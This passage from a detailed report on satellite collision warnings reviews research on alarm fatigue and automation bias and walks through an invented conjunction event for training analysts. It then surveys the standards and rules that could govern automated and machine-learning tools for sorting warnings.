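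The response times fit the theory. Students with the miss-prone aid acted on its alarms at once, since those alarms were always right. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than four times as long, and were slower than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms. Dixon and colleagues think these students checked the gauge again before answering, though they also accepted about a third of the false alarms.

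The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to watch the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their average tracking error on the joystick task before any alarm was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for the other two groups. The researchers conclude that false alarms also made people less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. However, the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, and each group had only eight students, with one excluded from the miss-prone group.

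Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The extra alarms may have interrupted the students more often. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have made the students distrust the aid altogether. Or the students may have glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm more quickly.

An earlier eye-tracking experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. When false alarms were frequent, people looked more at the raw data and less at their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Some other experiments have found that misses also slightly reduce compliance, but Dixon and colleagues found no such effect.

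In a more recent experiment, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*) examined how much the effects of errors depend on people noticing them. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and made misses as easy to notice as false alarms. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by similar amounts. The main split still remained, with people following the alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses and relying on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

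Satellite operators are more likely to notice false alarms than missed threats. They often see a warning withdrawn, but they may never learn that an untracked fragment passed 20 m away. If the experimental results apply to them, they will trust warnings less but continue to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, whether or not that is justified.

How often an aid misses problems probably matters too. Dixon and colleagues' aid missed 80% of failures, and the students, who expected this, caught nearly all of them. Skitka's aid missed only 6% of events, and its users missed about 41% of the events it missed. People may watch more carefully when an aid fails often, but the two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Satellite operators seldom learn of a miss, so their experience is closer to that of Skitka's students.

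### Evidence from satellite operations

No published survey or experiment appears to measure how satellite operators' responses change after many false alarms. The direct evidence is mainly arguments and a few interviews.

In the conference abstract *Alarm Fatigue as an Operational Safety Concern for Space Traffic Controllers*, Wiley, Roy and Anderson (2020) conclude that satellite operators are very likely to develop alarm fatigue. They base this on published work about collision warnings and about alarm fatigue in other fields, such as medicine. They argue that fatigue is particularly common where false alarms are frequent and a missed alarm would have serious consequences, and that collision warning meets both conditions. They note that the US military provided data on 308,984 events in 2017.

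That is about 850 events a day, but they were spread among operators around the world, and fatigue depends on how many reach each person. The number may be manageable for an analyst at ESA, where only about two alerts per satellite needed detailed analysis each week, but may be too high for one at a small operator without good filtering.

Wiley and colleagues also in effect treat a warning as false or irrelevant when the operator chooses not to respond. This makes it hard to tell whether the operator ignored the warning out of fatigue or good judgement. Moriba Jah's column in Aerospace America has the same weakness.

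An operator could look for alarm fatigue in its own records by comparing weeks with few withdrawn warnings to weeks with many. For similar conjunctions, it could check how quickly analysts opened the messages and how often they asked for more tracking. Slower responses or fewer tracking requests after many false alarms would be evidence of fatigue, although a heavier workload could have the same effect.

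*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from a neighbouring field, with future users of MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. There were eight interviewees according to the text, but seven according to the table. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. Three were already testing the software, and the others came from a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron and from a telescope network that watches high orbits.

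The interviewees wanted to know why the software had selected a schedule, the confidence level of that choice and what could go wrong. They asked to preview the schedule because planned observations often failed for reasons users could not see. They also wanted alerts they could adjust to the mission and records of an object's past manoeuvres. One interviewee worried that the current system could confuse two satellites that changed places while no sensor was tracking them.

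They were also reluctant to give up control. One said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself". Another wanted a person to approve each schedule before the software carried it out, because people may have information that the software doesn't, such as a change in a commander's intentions.

These answers are useful for designing a collision-warning display, since an analyst might also want to see how old the tracking data are and how the other object has manoeuvred in the past. But Fitzgerald and colleagues asked about scheduling telescopes, where a failed observation can often be repeated later. They also recorded what people wanted from the software, not how they behaved with it. Skitka's students had accurate instruments and still followed wrong instructions, so operators who ask for an explanation may not check it. A requirement for human approval could become a formality if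 the software is nearly always right.

### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Air traffic control provides better evidence, because software warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close, and radar recordings show what happened next. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 such alerts from five US facilities and classed 47% as false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alarms did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, which suggests that false alarms had not led them to ignore warnings. They also did not let aircraft come too close more often.

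Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers often responded before the alert came. Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so the alert is a backup to their own judgement. This suggests that false alarms do less harm when people have an independent view of the danger and the time to use it. However, the study compared only five facilities, and just under half of the alerts were false, a far lower share than for satellite collision warnings.

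*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports a false-alarm rate closer to that of satellite warnings. Over 11 months, the system covering a region of West African upper airspace raised 315 conflict alerts. Three controllers reviewed them and found two to be genuine, a false-alarm rate of 99.4%. In 229 cases, the system had plotted one aircraft twice and raised an alert because the two plots were too close together.

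Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Seven (27%) said they simply suppressed these alarms because there were so many, while the other 19 (73%) said they analysed them first. Nineteen of the 26 reported a heavier workload, and ten said the false alarms made them less aware of the traffic situation. Most controllers therefore reported checking the alarms even though almost none were genuine, but these are their own accounts, and two genuine alerts in 11 months are too few to show how reliably they would have responded to a real danger. No incidents occurred, perhaps because the controllers also had other, more accurate alerts.

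A lack of response does not prove that an air traffic controller ignored an alert, and a satellite operator's decision not to move a satellite is just as ambiguous. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts were a nuisance at facilities handling aircraft en route, and 44% at those handling aircraft near airports.

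Pilots face a more urgent collision alarm than satellite operators do. TCAS, a cockpit system, tells them to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close, and they should begin to respond within five seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, studied 1,176 of these instructions using a year of radar data. Pilots failed to follow a substantial number correctly, and for some types of instruction, only about a third of responses were correct.

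The aircraft passed at a greater vertical distance when pilots followed the instructions correctly, so the errors mattered. The errors are not necessarily a sign of distrust, because a response could count as incorrect for being too slow or too weak, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. But the result shows that trained professionals can respond badly to an alarm designed for the danger they are in.

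### Days to decide, but almost no feedback

Satellite operators usually have days to respond to a warning, while pilots have seconds. Operators can request more tracking, ask the other operator about its plans and hold a meeting, so they are less likely to make mistakes out of haste or surprise. Checking a warning also takes little effort compared with acting on it. An operator who doubts every warning but always checks it may do well, whereas a pilot who stops to check a TCAS instruction may run out of time to follow it.

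Having days to respond also makes it easier for operators to ignore a warning without deciding to. Most high collision probabilities later fall, so waiting for the next message is usually reasonable. But an operator who always waits can miss the last chance to plan a burn. An operator may also relax after a warning is withdrawn, although the danger can return, as it did for NASA's Satellite B.

Many satellite operators can't check a warning against independent data the way air traffic controllers can. A controller can compare an alert with the radar display, but an operator with no tracking of its own has only the conjunction data message (CDM) and perhaps a second provider's message based on the same sensors. A small company that checks the underlying data may be doing little more than reading the covariance used to calculate the probability of collision.

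Satellite operators' lack of feedback is a bigger difference. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. An operator who moves a satellite never learns whether it would have been hit. One who doesn't move it learns that there was no collision, but a careless decision would almost certainly have had the same result.

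Experience can't teach operators how much to trust a warning. At ESA's 2018 rate of 28 avoidance manoeuvres a year, each at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, manoeuvres would prevent one collision about every 357 years on average. Even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, they would prevent one about every 36 years. Most analysts would finish their careers without handling a warning that would have ended in a collision, and those who did handle one would probably not know it.

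If software orders the manoeuvres, people no longer decide whether to comply with each warning. Their remaining job is to notice when the software or its data are wrong, which the students in Skitka's experiment did badly. But the automated aid in that experiment failed to announce six events in 100, whereas SpaceX reported a problem with only about one in 9,400 Starlink manoeuvres. The experiment therefore can't show how well a supervisor would notice failures that are hundreds of times rarer.

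## How should operators be trained to check a warning?

Operators should learn to check whether the tracking data can support a risk rating before they accept it, and should practise on events that an automated tool has rated wrongly. NASA's handbooks and courses explain how to check the orbit data behind a warning. No published course for conjunction analysts appears to teach how to check a learned model, and the best evidence on how to do so comes from laboratory experiments in other fields.

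### What the handbooks expect

The US military's 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons send warnings but have no mandate to assess risk, so operators must do it themselves or hire someone, according to NASA's current best-practices handbook (2026). The squadrons' own *Spaceflight Safety Handbook for Satellite Operators* covers how they find conjunctions and share the results, according to Budoni, Thorn and colleagues (2025) in *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar's Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations*. Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX have signed a third guide, AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which focuses on cooperation between operators.

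NASA published its practices because many operators did not know them and some assumed they would be a burden. It wants operators to test whether each conjunction is "actionable", meaning that the orbit data are good enough to base a decision on. This test is in the technical appendices, which are now in a separate volume, *NASA Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook, Volume 2* (Krage, 2026).

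In the previous edition, NASA (2023) explains that an operator can apply the rules for judging an orbit using only the conjunction data message (CDM). An operator can rely on an orbit that passes every rule. If the orbit fails one, an expert should examine the raw observations, but only NASA and the US military have access to them, so an outside operator would have to ask for help or wait for new tracking.

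### An invented event

The four invented messages below describe a fragment due to pass a working satellite. The combined radius is 5 m and, for simplicity, the uncertainty (S) is the same in every direction. An automated tool labels the event "low risk" each time, because the probability of collision (Pc) stays far below 1 in 10,000.

| Invented message | Days to closest approach | Fragment last observed (days before closest approach) | Predicted miss | S | Pc |
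|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1,500 m | 2,600 m | about 1 in 640,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 260 m | 1,600 m | about 1 in 210,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 240 m | 1,600 m | about 1 in 210,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 250 m | 1,600 m | about 1 in 210,000 |

An analyst opens message 4 and has to decide whether to accept the label.

### Checking the orbit data

The analyst starts with the age and number of the fragment's observations, because data on the secondary object are almost always weaker than data on the satellite. Nobody has observed this fragment for 2.5 days, so the forecast has to cover the 5.5 days from the last observation to closest approach. By NASA's rule of thumb, a forecast should not be longer than the fit span, the period of observations from which the software calculated the orbit. Suppose the fit span here is eight days, so the orbit passes this check. It would have failed with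 a fit span of five days.

A long fit span can make the prediction less accurate because it includes old observations. When observations are scarce, the military's software lengthens the span to include more of them. The resulting orbit may be good enough to help a sensor find the object again but too poor for assessing a conjunction. A very short span often means that the object has manoeuvred and the software has discarded the observations from before the burn.

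The message also gives the share of observations that the software kept. If it rejected many, some of those may have belonged to a neighbouring object. Another figure, the weighted residual, compares the observations' distance from the fitted orbit with the sensors' normal error. It should be about 1. A much higher value means the orbit fits badly, and a value below 1 often means there were too few observations. In this example, both figures are normal for the fragment.

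Next, the analyst checks whether the covariance is plausible. If it is full of zeros, or if its position entries are each ten Earth radii, the real covariance is missing. The military's software inserts the ten-Earth-radii default when it can't calculate a precise orbit and uses a rougher method instead, which is typically wrong by 1 to 2 km in low orbit. This default makes Pc practically zero, so a tool that sorts by Pc would put the event at the bottom of its list.

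The fragment has a real covariance, and its size is plausible. If the error grows with the square of the forecast span, 2,600 m at 7 days corresponds to about 1,600 m at 5.5 days, which matches the second message.

The analyst then compares successive messages. Between the first and second, the predicted position moved by at most 1,760 m. This is less than the 2,600 m of uncertainty in the first message, so the two messages agree. A shift of more than three times the earlier message's S should happen only about 1% of the time. If one occurs, the analyst should suspect an understated covariance, a manoeuvre or observations of the wrong object.

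The near-perfect agreement between messages 2, 3 and 4 is not evidence that the forecast is right, because all three rely on the same old observations of the fragment. The small changes between them come from new data about the satellite. A trainee who counts messages instead of observations would think the forecast had been confirmed three times, when no new observation of the fragment has tested it.

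### Scaling the uncertainty

So far the data have passed every check. The problem appears when the analyst recalculates Pc with larger and smaller values of S and leaves the predicted miss at 250 m:

| S | Pc |
|---|---|
| 3,200 m (doubled) | about 1 in 820,000 |
| 1,600 m (as reported) | about 1 in 210,000 |
| 800 m | about 1 in 54,000 |
| 400 m | about 1 in 16,000 |
| 200 m | about 1 in 7,000 |
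| 100 m | about 1 in 18,000 |
| 50 m | about 1 in 54 million |

The collision probability (Pc) rises as the position uncertainty (S) falls, and at an S of 200 m it passes the threshold of 1 in 10,000. The reported Pc is therefore low only because the fragment's position is so uncertain, an effect called dilution. If the tracking had ruled out a collision, a smaller S would have lowered Pc further. Trainees can learn that a low Pc is not evidence of safety if halving the uncertainty raises it.

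Analysts don't need to write their own software for this. Budoni and colleagues describe an ESA program that can scale the covariance and calculate the maximum Pc, and Satcat plots how Pc changes with the covariance, the size of the objects and space weather. The analyst should also check the relative speed, because the usual two-dimensional formula can fail in slow encounters. Budoni and colleagues cite a study of 80,453 conjunctions in which this formula and a three-dimensional method gave strongly different results in 5.6% of cases.

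### Space weather, operators and a second source

The analyst checks the space-weather forecast because a solar storm would change the drag on both objects. The military's atmosphere software has a storm model that switches on when Dst, an index of magnetic disturbance, is forecast to fall below −75 nanotesla. In 2023 NASA called the model's recent performance disappointing, so a forecast below that level is a reason to trust the predicted positions less.

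NASA also uses a plot that shows how Pc would change if the drag on either object were up to about three times higher or lower than assumed. If Pc hardly changes across the plot, a storm matters little. If today's Pc is the highest value on the plot, an error in the drag could only lower the risk. The dangerous pattern is a low Pc today with much higher values nearby. In the invented event, no storm is forecast.

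The analyst also needs to know whether the secondary can manoeuvre and who operates it. On space-track.org, the military's website, operators can mark a satellite as active or dead and as manoeuvrable or not, and a directory lists their contacts. If the secondary can manoeuvre, NASA wants the two operators to agree which satellite will move and to keep the other on its published path until the pass is over. The secondary in the invented example is a fragment, so it has no operator to contact.

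Finally, the analyst looks for a second data source. It is normal for the values to differ. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) explains that NASA and the US military can calculate different values for the same close approach without either being wrong, because they use different data. The analyst should compare the inputs, particularly the date of the last observation and the assumed size of the objects. Averaging the two Pc values would hide the reason they differ.

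A commercial service may also be less independent than it looks. NASA warns that some companies fill gaps in their own catalogues with the military's public orbits, which are too inaccurate for this work. It recommends using the military's service alongside any commercial one. If a second provider in the invented event also reports a low Pc but has no observations of its own, its message adds no evidence that the risk is low.

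### Overruling the label

The analyst should replace "low risk" with "undetermined" and ask for more tracking. An undetermined risk is not in itself a reason to move the satellite, because a burn based on poor data could bring the objects closer together.

The analyst should request new tracking data early. Hejduk (2017) explained in the NASA course *Collision Avoidance "Short Course" Part I* that the military sent its sensors only one set of tracking requests a day. A requested observation could also fail because a sensor was out of service, a more important object needed the time, or the software assigned the observation to the wrong satellite. If that schedule still applies, the analyst has about three chances to get new data, and should prepare a possible burn in the meantime.

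Suppose new tracking cuts S to 300 m. If the predicted miss is now 1,200 m, Pc is about 1 in 21 million and halving S would lower it further, so the label "low risk" is now correct. If the predicted miss is 150 m, Pc is about 1 in 8,200 and the operator should get ready to move the satellite.

The fragment will probably prove harmless. Pc would pass 1 in 10,000 only if the new predicted miss were less than about 243 m, and the chance of that is roughly 1%, given the uncertainty in message 4. Trainees need to know this, or they may decide after a few harmless outcomes that overruling the label was a mistake. They were right to ask for an observation, because it requires few resources and they could not answer the question from the old data.

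Training should also cover what each tool's labels mean. Satcat recommends planning a manoeuvre only when a message shows a high risk and is actionable. Whether it is actionable depends on the time left, the quality of the orbit data and whether Pc is diluted. When the software doesn't recommend planning a manoeuvre, the risk may be low or the data may be too poor to act on, and an analyst should respond differently in each case.

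### Extra checks for a learned model

If the label came from a learned model, the analyst should also check whether the event resembles the model's training data. The simplest test is to compare each input, such as altitude, relative speed, object type and solar activity, with its range in that data. Each input can be within range even when the combination is unusual, so the software should also display the most similar past events and how they ended. If none is similar enough, the analyst should ignore the model's rating and use the ordinary checks.

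Operators should pay particular attention to solar activity, because the NASA and ESA training data date from between 2015 and 2019, when the Sun was mostly growing quieter. A model fitted to those years will have been trained on few strong solar storms.

A learned model can also help identify unreliable forecasts. Mashiku and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise events whose predicted miss distance varied a lot from message to message. It correctly classified 85% of these events and 86.5% of the rest. Forecasts tended to be unreliable when there were few observations and when the predicted miss distance was small compared with the stated uncertainty, both of which an analyst could check by eye.

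The analyst should next check whether the model's result differs from the physics calculation. The two may legitimately differ, because the model forecasts what the collision probability (Pc) will be later, while the physics software calculates the current one. But the analyst should be able to give a reason for the difference, such as tracking that is due tomorrow. The model should never remove an event that the physics calculation has put on the list.

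Agreement between the physics software and the learned model is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these models take the calculated Pc as an input. In the invented event, both would probably rate the risk as low, and both would rely on the same diluted Pc.

The last check is to read the model's explanation, if it gives one. For the invented event, a method such as SHAP might show that the low Pc and the steady miss distance lowered the rating most. This would be useful because the analyst already knows that the Pc is diluted and that the miss distance is steady only because new observations are lacking.

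An explanation of this kind can't show whether the covariance is realistic, and a large weight doesn't prove that an input matters. Mashiku and colleagues gave one statistical measure a high weight in their rule-based system because it had separated safe from unsafe events well in an earlier test, but it turned out to contribute nothing meaningful to the decision. Trainees should therefore practise with some wrong ratings that come with sensible-looking explanations.

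### What training experiments have found

People check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later looked at significantly more of the data needed to verify a diagnosis, but the training did not eliminate inadequate checking. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

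This suggests that satellite operators need to experience the tool's mistakes in training as well as read about them in the manual. An exercise should let a trainee accept a wrong "low risk" label, discover the error and find the number in the message that they could have used to catch it. The instructor should record which data the trainee opened, since a trainee can reach the right answer by luck.

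Rarity itself also makes dangers easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed and one that worked. They gave people short practice sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. Afterwards, people continued to search well for rare targets without feedback.

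Conjunction analysts get almost no feedback on the job, so practice sessions that provide it could help them. An instructor could prepare 20 short series of messages, make half of the series dangerous or undetermined, and reveal the answer after each. This might make analysts more suspicious in their daily work than the real odds justify. That would be acceptable if it led them to request more tracking, but not if it led to more burns.

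Simulated misses can help analysts maintain the habit of checking warnings between courses. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. A satellite operator could add an invented event with a wrong "low risk" label to an analyst's queue. The event would have to be unmistakably identified as simulated as soon as anyone began to plan a burn or call another operator. Some exercises should also involve false alarms, because practice with one kind of error may not improve analysts' response to the other.

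None of these experiments involved satellite operators, and the tasks lasted minutes or hours, while a conjunction develops over days and analysts hand it over from one shift to the next. An operator that adopts such training should test it, for example by comparing how many planted errors its analysts catch before the course, just after it and six months later.

### Existing courses and exercises

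NASA and the French space agency CNES held a short course on collision avoidance in September 2017. Hejduk's part covered theory, including how sensors collect observations, how software calculates an orbit, where the covariance comes from and what a CDM contains. It also taught how to judge the quality of an orbit. That year, NASA (2017) also ran operations training at its Goddard centre, with a lesson on covariance and how to make it more realistic.

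There is also material for small operators. NASA (2021) briefed its institute for small satellites on the handbook, and the handbook's 2023 edition includes a worked example of a sample event in an appendix. NASA also offers free software for calculating Pc, with test cases.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Screening Testset Users Guide* (2026) accompanies an exercise for people who build or run screening software. The exercise provides ephemerides and the conjunctions that a validated program found among them, so a team can compare its own software's results. The office expects the answers to be nearly complete but does not guarantee it, and warns against using the set to validate software for operations. The exercise also doesn't test whether an analyst would recognize a misleadingly low Pc.

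The contents of Hejduk's course don't include learned models, and the course predates most of the research on them. An operator that buys a tool based on such a model today would have to write its own lessons. It could keep the course's orbit checks unchanged and add the comparison with training data, the planted errors and the misleading explanations.

### Fleets too large for case-by-case review

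Operators of a fleet like Starlink cannot apply all these checks to every conjunction. They have to check samples and exceptions, and their training has to prepare them for that.

Checking a purely random sample is a slow way to find rare faults. SpaceX reported a problem with about one in 9,400 manoeuvres, so an auditor who checked 100 a day would find a problem about once every three months. Random checks of the conjunctions that the software dismissed are slow for the same reason. If 300 random dismissals contain no mistakes, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to check about 30,000 dismissals and find no mistakes.

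Auditors should take most of their sample from the events where a mistake is most likely, such as those with old tracking data, newly launched objects or a learned model whose result differs from the physics calculation. They also need a smaller random sample, because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected.

Escalation rules determine which events the software must send to a person at once. Good candidates are events with a missing covariance, a secondary object that can manoeuvre but has no published path, or a Pc that would exceed the threshold if the uncertainty shrank. The last rule would create a manageable amount of work. Each NASA spacecraft in low orbit had about one to four such events a year, measured half a day before closest approach. At the same rates and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 10,000 satellites would have about 30 to 110 a day, which would take 5 to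 18 hours to check at ten minutes each.

When operators have several events to assess at once, the amount of debris a collision would create can help to rank them. NASA examined 1,734 conjunctions with a Pc of at least 1 in 10,000. Only 122 of them also had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision that would produce more than 1,000 trackable fragments. NASA suggests that an operator with more conjunctions than it can handle might accept a Pc ten times higher when a collision would create little debris. Such a collision can still destroy the satellite, so the rule protects the orbital environment more than the operator.

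Someone must also investigate when warnings stop arriving. Suppose a satellite usually has 20 new conjunctions a week, arriving independently. The chance of a week with none is about 2 in a billion, so if no messages arrive for a week, something has almost certainly broken. For a satellite that usually has two a week, the chance is 14%, so a week without messages is only weak evidence of a fault. The operator can set an alarm for each satellite based on its usual rate of conjunctions, and staff can test the alarm by cutting off the messages in an exercise.

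Even a long list of warnings can omit a dangerous close pass. Every few months, analysts could choose a past period with few warnings, recalculate the orbits using tracking data that arrived later, and search for close passes that the software had missed or rated as low risk. This would reveal some missed threats among catalogued objects.

Finally, staff need practice in taking manual control. NASA wants every automated system to let ground staff pause or cancel a planned manoeuvre, and suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves its satellite. OneWeb and SpaceX needed such a suspension in 2021. An exercise should make the team use these controls, contact the other operator, plan a burn without the usual software and publish the new path.

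The exercise should use realistic deadlines. A file that just misses one of the military's regular screenings may take up to 16 hours to come back, so a team that starts ten hours before closest approach can't rely on those screenings and has to know a faster way to get a file screened. The instructor can also simulate a failed burn, after which the team must quickly send out a corrected path.

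## Which assurance standards could apply, and what evidence would satisfy them?

No rule in force appears to require proof that a learned model for sorting collision warnings works. Existing rules cover message formats, operator conduct and software development. The most detailed guidance on learned models comes from aviation. An operator could still use these rules and the aviation guidance to build a convincing case for a sorting tool, provided that conventional software keeps checking every conjunction.

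| Rule | What it governs | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCSDS standard | Format of conjunction data messages (CDMs) | Nobody, unless a contract, licence or law cites it | In use since 2013; revision in draft since 2024 |
| NASA requirements | Collision avoidance | NASA's own missions | In force since 2023 |
| FCC debris rules | Collision avoidance | Operators with a US licence | Adopted in 2020; the FCC proposed a rewrite in 2025 |
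| EU Space Act | Licensing and collision avoidance | European operators, and foreign ones serving the EU | Still a proposal |
| ECSS standards | Development of space software | Suppliers whose contracts cite them | Latest editions from 2025 |
| ECSS handbook | Machine learning in space systems | Nobody, because it is advice | Available since 2024 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Aviation companies seeking approval | Guidance from 2024; formal rules proposed in 2025 |
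| EUROCAE and SAE standard | Development of aircraft systems that use AI | Aviation companies, once regulators accept it | Still a draft in late 2025 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | Providers and users of AI in the EU | In force; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |

### The message format

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on data formats, issued the CDM standard in June 2013. The standard lets one organisation's software read another's warnings. *Blue Books*, the CCSDS list of recommended standards, records corrections up to October 2021 and an equivalent international standard, ISO 19389.

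Conforming to ISO (2014) does not guarantee that a warning is correct, because the standard does not cover how conjunctions are predicted, how the probability of collision (Pc) is calculated, or how accurate the assessment is. A message can therefore conform even if its covariance is far too small. The format has a field for naming the Pc method, but none for a learned model's version or training data.

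The format of conjunction data messages is also changing. CCSDS's *Conjunction Data Message* (2024) is a draft revision. The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Data Message CDM Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2025) combines the 2013 standard with a draft revision and adds its own changes, some prompted by early users. A learned model could handle a field incorrectly if the field's meaning has changed, so a new format is a reason to retest the model.

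According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Spec 001 v2.1 CDM* (2026), a conjunction data message (CDM) should give operators enough information to assess the risk and design a manoeuvre. A correctly formatted message can still fall short if its tracking data are poor.

### NASA and FCC duties

Under NPR 8079.1, a NASA procedural requirement, the agency's missions must work with its own conjunction assessment teams, such as CARA. A NASA mission therefore can't replace CARA's assessment with a rating from a vendor's model. If CARA adopted a sorting model, NASA's general software rules would apply, but NPR 8079.1 sets no minimum recall for such a model. NASA's best practices are advisory for operators outside the agency.

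The FCC's rules bind any operator that needs a US licence. Applicants must certify that when they receive a conjunction warning, they will take all possible steps to assess the risk and will reduce it if necessary. Those steps may include contacting the other operator, sharing ephemerides and changing the satellite's orientation or operations. The FCC can also add conditions to a licence, such as the one that requires SpaceX to report its manoeuvres every six months.

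The certification covers how an operator responds to a warning, but not how it chooses which warnings to examine first. If an operator's model ranked a dangerous conjunction at the bottom of a list, the operator might have broken the commitment in its certification. But FCC rules don't require the model to be tested beforehand, so the agency would probably learn of the problem only after an accident or a complaint.

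### The proposed EU Space Act

The EU Space Act would go further than either set of US rules, but it is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in June 2025, and the EU's governments and Parliament have been rewriting it since. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 governments still disagreed about what it should cover, how it should treat satellites with both civil and military uses, and who should enforce it. WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) reports that Parliament's industry committee approved its own version on 19 November by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* (2026) reports that a dozen US officials met European diplomats in Brussels the same day to argue against the proposal.

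A March 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, would require European operators to subscribe to the EU's free collision-avoidance service. Operators would have to supply predicted orbits that include planned manoeuvres and "realistic covariances", and, for satellites in low orbit, have someone available to respond within eight hours. An avoidance manoeuvre would have to reduce the risk to at most a tenth of the alert threshold, for example to 1 in 100,000 or less if the threshold were 1 in 10,000.

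The same draft would require collision-avoidance providers to check the data that operators send, calibrate their sensor data and have a person available within an hour. For satellites in low orbit, it recommends that providers reassess the risk every hour when there is new information. It would also require them to calculate Pc with techniques "whose soundness is generally accepted". That requirement would probably prevent a neural network from replacing the usual calculation, because no learned method is generally accepted yet. It would still allow a provider to use a model to sort conjunctions, as long as each Pc is left unchanged.

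The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) required a provider to give its users "a decision" in time to manoeuvre. The Council's draft changes this to "a recommendation", which leaves the decision with the operator.

These requirements would largely not apply to a sorting tool in an operator's own control room. The Commission's text applies them to the services that non-EU operators choose, and the Council wants to remove collision-avoidance providers from the Act's scope, as Gleiss Lutz's *EU Space Act Update* explains. The Council's draft would also require testing of a spacecraft's components and subsystems. That could cover avoidance software on the satellite, but is unlikely to cover a sorting tool on the ground.

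For constellations of 100 or more satellites, the draft requires a design that allows automated collision avoidance. This encourages automation, but the draft sets no test for it, and its annexes on collision avoidance and constellations do not mention AI. The draft does require operators of these constellations to compare their collision risk after a year with the estimate made at licensing, which could reveal that an automated system was performing worse than expected.

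The Commission could fine an offender up to twice the profit gained or loss avoided, or up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover if those amounts cannot be determined. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Council and Parliament both want the Act to apply 36 months after it enters into force, so if it became law in 2027, operators would have until 2030.

### European software standards

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes the engineering standards that ESA and other European customers put into their contracts. ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software development and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software quality assurance. Both require more work for software whose failure would do more harm, on a scale from category A (catastrophic consequences) to category D (minor consequences).

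A sorting tool's category would depend on what else could catch its mistakes. If an error by the tool could leave a conjunction unseen by everyone, it could contribute to the loss of a satellite, which would call for a high category. A lower category would be easier to justify if separate software still showed analysts every conjunction above a fixed Pc.

Under these standards, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the design and code, and test the result. This suits a program that calculates Pc, since an engineer can check each equation. The process works less well for a learned model, whose behaviour comes from its training data, because engineers can't trace a requirement such as "rank dangerous conjunctions near the top" to any line of code. A team could verify every line of the program and still have a model that fails on small fragments during solar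 storms.

ECSS published a machine-learning handbook in November 2024 with guidance on developing reliable learned functions and on verifying and validating them. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so a customer that wants a supplier to follow one has to write the relevant parts into the contract. The handbook covers space systems in general, so an operator would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous conjunction and how many the model may miss.

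### What aviation could add

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed guidance on machine-learning systems in a neighbouring field. Its 2024 concept paper divides these systems into three levels: those that assist a person, work in a team with a person, or act more independently. A tool that sorts warnings for an analyst would fit the first level. A system that chose and started its own manoeuvres would fit the third, which the paper does not yet cover in detail.

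EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. It also expects them to test how well the model performs on new data, give users explanations they can act on, and monitor the system in service. Collision warning tools need all of these measures. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its approach into formal specifications.

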